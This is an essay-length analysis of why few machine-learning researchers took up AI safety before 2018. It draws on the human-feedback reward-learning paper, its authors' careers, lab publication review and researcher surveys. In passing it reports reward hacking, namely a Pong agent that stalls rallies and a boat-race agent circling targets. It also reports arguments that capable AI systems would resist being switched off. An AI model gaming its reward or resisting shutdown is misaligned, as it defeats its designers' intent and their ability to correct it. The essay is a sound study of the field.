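The reward predictor turns scores into a forecast of the person's choice. If it gives one clip a total of *a* points and the other *b*, the probability that the person will prefer the first clip is eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ). Chess ratings work similarly. For totals of 2 and 1, the formula gives 73 per cent. If the person then picks the second clip, training adjusts the predictor's scores. Christiano and his co-authors also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the forecast to 71 per cent and makes a careless answer less likely to change the scores too much. To save people's time, they trained several predictors at once and mostly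 asked about clips on which the predictors' forecasts differed.

The simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time. On eight standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons produced results nearly as good as training on the true score. Atari games were harder. The program did well at some, but it never got past the first level of Qbert when real people gave the feedback. Collecting 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, and a day of computing cost about $25.

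One experiment also produced reward hacking. When the program received all its feedback at the start, it sometimes learned to play Pong without losing points but without trying to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely. The program was exploiting a predictor that had captured only part of what people wanted. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the program learns.

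The paper opens by saying that reinforcement learning would become useful for many more tasks. Its first page also explains the researchers' concern about safety, citing Bostrom and Russell on the danger that a system's objectives might differ from people's values. Amodei told Wiblin that some colleagues at OpenAI now saw how safety research could work, while others said the work was just machine learning and did not see what it had to do with AGI. At a university, the paper might have seemed respectable because it was just machine learning.

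OpenAI later applied the safety paper's method to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of backflips, and used it to train ChatGPT. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Companies across the industry adopted it, and it helped turn language models into products.

### Posts, pay and influence

All four of the authors who worked at OpenAI have had remarkable careers.

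| Researcher | Employer or university in June 2016 | Next posts | Latest post known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | OpenAI | Chief executive of Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | OpenAI | Co-founder of Anthropic, where he studies how neural networks work |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley | OpenAI; Alignment Research Center; US AI Safety Institute | Board of the OpenAI Foundation |
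| John Schulman | OpenAI | Anthropic, in 2024 | Chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up he joined in 2025 |

The remaining authors were Steinhardt and Mané. Mané's later career is harder to trace, and he would be worth asking about any drawbacks of safety work that the others avoided.

Amodei and Olah were well paid by academic standards from the start, and neither seems to have lost a job or a paper over safety. According to Transformer, the average computer science PhD student now earns roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. OpenAI was a nonprofit when Amodei joined, and he told Wiblin that he had no interest in getting rich from AGI. He and Olah have since become part owners of Anthropic, one of the world's most valuable AI companies. They also gained influence. When Amodei went to the White House in 2023, Vice-President Kamala Harris and Commerce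 Secretary Gina Raimondo told Anthropic that the government was now watching AI companies closely.

Christiano probably gave up the most money. He left OpenAI voluntarily, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and then went into government. Both moves must have cost him a great deal compared with staying in industry. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* records his appointment as head of AI safety at the institute. His job there was to design and run tests of the most advanced AI models, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*.

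Christiano's government appointment also brought the closest thing to a professional penalty that any of the four is known to have faced. In 2024 Fudzilla, a technology news site, repeated a VentureBeat report in which two anonymous sources described anger among staff at NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute. Some staff had reportedly threatened to resign because they saw Christiano as an "AI doomer" and worried that his links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, would damage the agency's reputation for objectivity. Raimondo appointed him despite the reported objections. The account is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, but it describes the kind of hostility that the stigma explanation predicts, and this hostility came long after the subject had become respectable.

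Christiano has since returned to OpenAI. He has joined the board of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He will also attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

### Commercial pressure and publication review

Working for a private company does not protect safety researchers from the company itself, whose interests may change.

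Jacob Hilton, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from its commercial side. Even as the business grew, there was room for research without an obvious commercial use. He suspected that this would be different now. Hilton went on to run the Alignment Research Center.

From about 2022, as OpenAI and DeepMind turned their research into products, both companies restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of their comments were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. Researchers began to avoid projects they did not expect to pass review. A former researcher also said it was much easier to publish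 claims about how good AI would be than about its dangers.

Google Brain had encouraged Amodei and Olah to publish in 2016, when a paper about a cleaning robot's mistakes did not threaten any company's sales. Six years later, a paper about the faults of a company's own chatbot could hurt that company's sales. Researchers who drop a project because a lawyer may block it behave much like students who avoid a topic because a professor may sneer at it. But the cause is commercial, so more respect for AI safety would not remove it. More respect might even make the problem worse, since a critic whom people believe can do a company more harm.

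These restrictions came too late to affect anyone's decision to enter the field before 2018, but they matter for judging how good the protection was. Someone who joined OpenAI's safety team in 2017 was relying on a nonprofit with a sympathetic donor on its board, and could not have known how long either would last. Within about four years, Amodei, Olah and several others left and started their own company. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, the Amodeis said they wanted to bring together people who shared one vision of safety research.

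### Safety work or capability work

A sceptic could argue, with a lot of evidence, that these people succeeded by making AI more powerful, so their careers do not show that anyone rewarded safety research. Before writing about safety, Amodei helped lead work at Baidu on Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser that MIT Technology Review named among the ten breakthrough technologies of 2016. He later worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made OpenAI famous. Schulman had invented the learning algorithm that trained the backflipping robot. When the Amodeis listed what their team was known for, they began with GPT-3 and Olah's work on DeepDream, a program that generates dreamlike images, and mentioned "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" later.

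The usual reply is that safety research was hard to separate from research on AI capabilities. Amodei gave Wiblin an early example from Universe, an OpenAI project for training programs on thousands of online games. In a boat race, the program was supposed to finish the course quickly, but it earned points by hitting targets along the way. It found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there without ever finishing. Universe was meant to make AI more general, but it also produced one of the best illustrations of reward hacking. Amodei had been excited about the project partly because he expected it to produce such examples.

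Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs a model that can understand what people are asking for, and early language models were not good enough. One founder of Anthropic said this was "the whole reason for scaling these models up". Another recalled that research on how models improve with size was part of the safety team's work at OpenAI, because the team thought good forecasts would make people take it and its subject seriously. Anthropic still says it favours an empirical approach to safety, which requires powerful models to experiment on.

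This reply is convincing about the backflip paper, whose method made programs both more useful and easier to direct, but less so about GPT-3. Better feedback may have required larger models, but those models would have been worth building, and worth a great deal of money, even if nobody had cared about safety. The people who say that safety work cannot be separated from work on capabilities also run a company that sells capable AI and describes itself as devoted to safety, so they have an interest in believing it.

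The objection concerns whether anyone rewarded safety research, while the strong version of the stigma explanation is about whether the field punished it. The four careers show that people could be openly associated with AI safety in 2016 and still get jobs, money and attention. But there may have been a penalty that these four never felt because they were so good at work that was in high demand. A laboratory would have tolerated eccentric opinions about extinction from the inventor of a leading algorithm or the head of a successful speech project.

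Christiano comes closest to avoiding this problem, since he is known almost entirely for alignment. A grant from the Future of Life Institute supported him while he worked on "Concrete Problems" (2016), and OpenAI then hired him to do safety research. Yet his most famous idea was also the most profitable piece of safety research of its time. There was never comparable commercial demand for work on side effects, the first problem listed in "Concrete Problems", and Alex Turner, who took it up in 2018, still had to rely on safety donors.

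## Researchers who stayed away, and their reasons

The weak version of the stigma explanation is about researchers who considered AI safety but stayed away out of fear. Nobody kept a list of them, and they have no safety careers to trace. The best substitute is confidential surveys of and interviews with machine learning researchers, starting in the spring of 2016.

### Private opinion in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of people who had published at the NIPS and ICML conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (about 21 per cent) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The survey was confidential. The invitation did not mention its subject, so people with strong opinions about AI risk had no special reason to reply. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample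 of non-respondents, so the results lean slightly towards junior researchers, who had more to fear from their colleagues.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) quoted a short argument by Stuart Russell. He repeated his warning about machines that pursue a badly chosen objective and resist being switched off, and added a point from mathematics. If a machine controls *n* variables and its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a program might control a car's route, speed and distance from the car in front, with an objective that counts only journey time. If a smaller gap allows a slightly higher speed, the program will shrink the gap to almost nothing.

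| Question | Lower two answers | Middle answer | Upper two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | No: 30% | Moderately important: 31% | Important, or among the most important: 39% |
| How valuable is it to work on this today, compared with other problems in AI? | Less: 63% | Equally: 28% | More: 8% |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Easier: 26% | Equally: 42% | Harder: 33% |
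| How much should society prioritise AI safety research? | Less: 11% | As now: 41% | More: 47% |

In the survey, 70 per cent thought the problem at least moderately important, but 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33 per cent held both opinions. They had no colleagues to impress when they filled in the survey, so fear is a poor explanation of their answers. Andrew Ng had said much the same in public, explaining that he did not know how to work on the problem productively.

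The survey also gives a rough idea of how many people stigma could have kept out. About 8 per cent of respondents thought Russell's problem more valuable to work on than others in the field. If they were typical, nearly 140 of the 1,634 authors held this view. Hardly any of them can have been working on the problem, since OpenAI's safety team had only two members a year later. So perhaps 100 published researchers thought it more worth working on than most of their field's problems but were working on something else.

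The true number could easily be 60 or 200, because each person answered only a random selection of the questions. Nobody asked these researchers why they had not switched. Some may have feared ridicule, lacked funding for the work, or thought that somebody with different skills should do it. The 28 per cent who thought the problem was as valuable as other problems had no particular reason to move.

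### Whether public talk was harsher than private opinion

Oren Etzioni told an audience in 2018 that worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. A survey of AI researchers makes this look exaggerated. Its lead author, Katja Grace, wrote for AI Impacts that public statements alone could not show whether the researchers who voiced concern were a loud minority or the "vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". She thought the survey had found wider concern among researchers who had not spoken out.

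Researchers also seem to have misjudged one another. More than half of those surveyed guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but their forecasts varied enormously. If they were equally wrong about each other's opinions of the danger, a worried researcher could have kept quiet among colleagues who partly agreed. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it would let stigma survive even when few people privately felt contempt. The survey didn't test for it, because respondents compared their views with their colleagues' only on dates.

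The results may have corrected some of these misjudgments. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, so from then on a nervous student could cite its figures.

The survey may overstate how much hidden support safety research had. Ticking a box requires no commitment, and a person might agree that an argument points at an important problem while thinking less of a colleague who devotes a career to it. The quoted argument compared the machine to a genie and King Midas but did not mention extinction, which was the part that made David Krueger's labmates stare at him. The survey's definition of safety research was also broad, and included policy work on the public benefits of AI and work on making programs easier to understand.

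In answer to another question, 74 respondents described something that people misunderstood when they worried about AI. Thirteen thought that people underestimated how far away AGI was at the current rate of progress, and another ten said that people overestimated the current technology in some other way. Only seven blamed fiction. In private, then, researchers mostly raised objections that an engineer might raise to any ambitious forecast.

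### Surveys since 2016

In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the survey. This time 68 per cent wanted society to give AI safety more priority. The increase from 47 per cent is hard to interpret because the definition had changed. The new one described safety as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends, which few engineers would oppose. The 2016 definition had listed research on existential risk among its examples.

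In 2019, 15 per cent of the machine learning authors surveyed rated themselves "very familiar" with AI safety in this broad sense, a rating defined in the survey as having worked on the topic. Only 3 per cent were hearing of it for the first time.

Thirty-one per cent of the same people said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly. People are more willing to take such stands in a survey than at work, and opposition to these weapons was already popular. Still, these answers do not suggest that the profession avoided moral questions for fear of trouble.

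AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, has repeated the 2016 survey three times, with mostly the same questions. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which it published in September 2026, gives the newest results. The dates below are the surveyed researchers' combined estimates of when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

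| Year of survey | Researchers | Date for an even chance | Median probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% (an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% (the same wording) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% (extinction, or an equally severe and permanent loss of human power) |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% (the same wording as in 2023) |

According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the 2024 round of its survey and analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies. About half of the researchers put the probability of disaster at 10 per cent or more, and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. The sample probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names.

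Critics have questioned what such numbers mean. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 survey worded its questions about extinction. Someone asked for the probability of a catastrophe has to give a number, even if they had never thought about that catastrophe before.

A team at University College London avoided this problem by asking more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) believe the survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, was the largest of its kind. The team collected the answers in the summer of 2024, only a few months before the AI Impacts survey. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers told "a very different story" from the public debate about existential threats.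 According to figures from the same survey published by Tech Brew (2025), 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9 per cent saw more risks than benefits.

The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of disaster at one in ten when asked and otherwise not think about it, as many drivers do with accidents. This suggests that researchers may have stayed away because the danger was seldom on their minds, rather than out of fear or disagreement. In 2016, a third of respondents had thought only a little, or very little, about when machines might outperform people.

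Opinion seems to have moved again since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Most of the early safety researchers did not go nearly that far in public before 2018.

### Hinton and Bengio on their delay

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had more freedom to speak than almost anyone else in the field, but neither made the danger from AI a main concern until 2023. That May, both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes.

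Hinton explained to the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, and that he no longer thought so. He left Google at the same time, saying he wanted to discuss the dangers without having to consider how this affected the company. So he did feel some constraint at the end, but because of his job at Google rather than what other scientists would think.

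Bengio gave a similar reason to a US Senate committee that July. He said that he and others had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take only years or decades. In an essay the next month, he added that researchers, himself included, find it painful to think that their life's work could do great harm, so they are quick to accept arguments that it will not.

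These are recollections, and a scientist would rather remember being mistaken about a date than being afraid of his peers. But Bengio's behavior at the time supports his account. He argued openly with Krueger in front of his whole laboratory, and someone who privately agreed but was afraid to say so would have found it easier to stay out of the argument.

Their delay probably affected students more than it affected either man's own work. If the leaders of deep learning thought the danger was remote, students could stay away from AI safety because they trusted that judgment, without fearing disapproval. An outsider would have been unable to tell which motive a student had.

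### Gates's interviews

Vael Gates, a former student at Russell's Berkeley centre, came closer to asking researchers about their choices. In early 2022 Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had published at or submitted to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates presented arguments that very capable systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and would have an incentive to avoid being switched off, and asked what would motivate the researchers to work on these problems. Many of their objections were familiar, such as that AGI was a long way off or that people would test a system thoroughly before relying on it.

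The interviews are better evidence than a survey because people had to explain themselves. But they took place too late to show directly why anyone stayed away in 2014, when there were fewer jobs in AI safety and no large language models. Researchers who had avoided the subject for fear of looking foolish might also not have known that this was their reason, or might not have admitted it to a stranger who obviously took the subject seriously.

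### Hidden worries and missing victims

The evidence that people hid their worries is stronger than the evidence that anyone suffered for revealing them. Krueger remembers colleagues dropping careful hints about extinction well into the 2020s. The Center for AI Safety acknowledged in its introduction to *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which Hinton and Bengio signed, that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. The statement was meant to make this easier by giving people a single sentence to sign alongside hundreds of others.

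Some researchers still keep their fears about AI private, even though the stigma has faded. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned of "superhuman systems" that many of his colleagues privately feared could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Common Dreams reported. Discussing extinction is unlikely to seem eccentric at Anthropic, which describes itself as devoted to safety. Its employees may stay quiet for other reasons, such as loyalty, money or the wish to keep their influence.

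No machine learning researcher seems to have said publicly that a university refused them a post, or that a funder refused them a grant, because of their interest in AI safety before 2018. There also seems to be no first-hand account from anyone who gave up safety research because of colleagues' contempt, or who hid an interest in it until they had tenure. The nearest cases are milder. Krueger kept fairly quiet about his interest in his first months in Montreal, and DeepMind's first safety recruit was willing to work on the subject only part-time.

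The lack of any public complaint about losing a post over AI safety makes it unlikely that the field punished people often, but there could still have been a few bad cases. Hiring committees rarely give reasons, so a rejected applicant might never know that safety was the cause, and somebody who left for a job in finance has little reason to write about it. Suppose that ten researchers lost a post over safety and that each had a one in ten chance of saying so in public. The chance of hearing from none of them would be 35 per cent. With 50 such researchers, it would be about half of one per cent.

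### Rival explanations and the growth of the field

In 2014, Russell gave GiveWell five reasons why so few AI researchers studied long-term risk: doubts about seriousness, defensiveness, the need to neglect current projects, the lack of a technical framework and the fragmentation of the AI community. The community was large and international but had no single organisation to set guidelines. The notes from the conversation list only four other people to consult, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

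Researchers may also have stayed away because they expected advanced AI to be far off. Krueger has since proposed another reason, that alignment research had no practical use before large language models existed. Each explanation implies something about when researchers should have entered the field.

| Explanation | When entry should rise |
|---|---|
| Stigma, or doubts about seriousness | When respected researchers endorse the subject |
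| Defensiveness | When the warnings come from insiders instead of outsiders |
| Opportunity cost | When safety offers money and jobs to match ordinary research |
| Fragmentation | When a single body brings the field together |
| No technical framework | When papers set out problems that a student can start on |
| Long timelines | When researchers expect advanced AI sooner |
| No practical use | When companies need the results for their products |

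Fragmentation of the field is the weakest of these reasons for staying away, because safety research grew without a central body to direct it. The presidents of AAAI and IJCAI both signed the 2015 open letter, but they led only two of many organisations and did not order anyone to take up safety research.

Changes in timelines explain the early years poorly. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* pointed out that the combined forecast moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2059, and that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome did not change. Yet safety research grew a great deal in those six years, so a change in the typical researcher's beliefs cannot have caused the growth. The people who entered were not typical. Krueger and Jan Leike both changed direction because new results in deep learning had changed their expectations. Among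 researchers in general, forecasts shortened abruptly only between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast date moved 12 years earlier. That fits the late conversions of Hinton and Bengio well.

Researchers who expected superintelligence to be far off could still be concerned about it. Russell took part in the survey that Etzioni cited against Bostrom in 2016, and complained that Etzioni had completely misconstrued his answer.

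Opportunity cost alone does not explain why researchers stayed away from AI safety. Russell told GiveWell that a marginal improvement in an AI algorithm could be worth billions of dollars to a company or researcher, and such improvements became more valuable every year after 2012. That should have reduced entry into safety, but entry rose. Funding for safety was also rising, however, and researchers responded to it quickly. When the Future of Life Institute offered grants in 2015, nearly 300 teams applied within months. This suggests that the applicants were not afraid to be associated with the subject, although many proposed work that their colleagues would have found ordinary.

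Of Russell's five reasons, the lack of a framework is the one later events support best, partly because he had predicted useful results within a few years once researchers tried to develop one. The Berkeley papers and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in 2016, and workshops, board games for testing programs and student projects followed. But the same papers also raised the subject's status, as Chris Olah and his co-authors had intended. A student who entered the field in 2017 might have been waiting for a problem to solve or for the subject to become respectable, and the date alone cannot show which.

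Krueger has often been surprised at how few AI researchers took up alignment out of curiosity, since it offers the deep and novel problems that scientists are supposed to like. He says a later and larger wave of interest began in 2020, when GPT-3 could already do many useful things, but only for people who knew how to coax them out of it. Making a model do what its user wanted then became a commercial problem. Within a few years, most of the field accepted that there was an alignment problem, though many added that it was not an existential one.

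Once safety's standing rose, researchers took up the useful part of the subject but remained wary of extinction. If low standing had been the only obstacle, they should have become comfortable with the whole subject. Practical use explains the part they took up, but their continued wariness would have to be explained by stigma or by continued honest disagreement.

AI safety has recently grown more than at any earlier time in its history. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme became nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Naomi Saphra of Harvard called safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. By then, advanced AI seemed closer, safety jobs paid well, companies needed the work and Nobel-level scientists were endorsing it. Every explanation in the table except fragmentation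 predicts growth under those conditions, so this period is the least useful for deciding between them.

### The safety community's own part

Safety researchers also did some things that kept others away, such as not publishing at machine learning conferences. Krueger asked people outside universities why they did not, and according to Transformer they answered that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy. A machine learning student who learned about the field from its conferences could therefore have missed their work.

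The AI safety writing that outsiders found was often on LessWrong, where careful technical posts appeared alongside speculation about what imaginary AIs might decide. Krueger has warned LessWrong users that this mix led some established academics to place them at the peak of "mount stupid", the stage at which a beginner is most confident and knows least. The academics could defend this stigma, because they were judging arguments and evidence by their field's usual standards, and some of the arguments did badly. Researchers who shared the concern about AI but not the forum's habits therefore had reason to keep their distance from both.

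### Deep learning before 2012

Deep learning is a good comparison because the same community had neglected it only a few years earlier. In the 2000s most machine learning researchers preferred other methods and thought neural networks were a dead end. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun kept working on them with the help of institutional support. All three had university posts, and a small Canadian research programme that began in 2004 funded them and brought them together at meetings.

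Their subject involved no science fiction or warnings of doom, but it still met resistance that looks much like what safety researchers describe. Krueger noticed the similarity when students told him that their professors called alignment a waste of time. A field can evidently neglect a subject for years merely because most of its members think it will not work. Stigma may therefore have helped keep the number of early safety researchers small, but it is not needed to explain it.

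The neglect of deep learning is also better documented. Early in 2012 LeCun, a well-known professor, withdrew a paper from a leading computer vision conference and complained to its organisers that the reviewers had scored it absurdly low. No equally specific example of career harm is known among the early safety researchers. They may have met less hostility from reviewers, or they may have avoided it by submitting papers on robustness and reward learning that reviewers could judge by familiar standards.

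Researchers who were sceptical of AI safety in 2016 could remain so for years without ignoring any result, because the field had no equivalent of the contest AlexNet won in 2012. Everyone in computer vision already respected that contest, so resistance to deep learning ended quickly. Professors who had dismissed neural networks in 2011 could see the error rates a year later, and within a few years the largest technology companies were competing to hire people who understood the technology.
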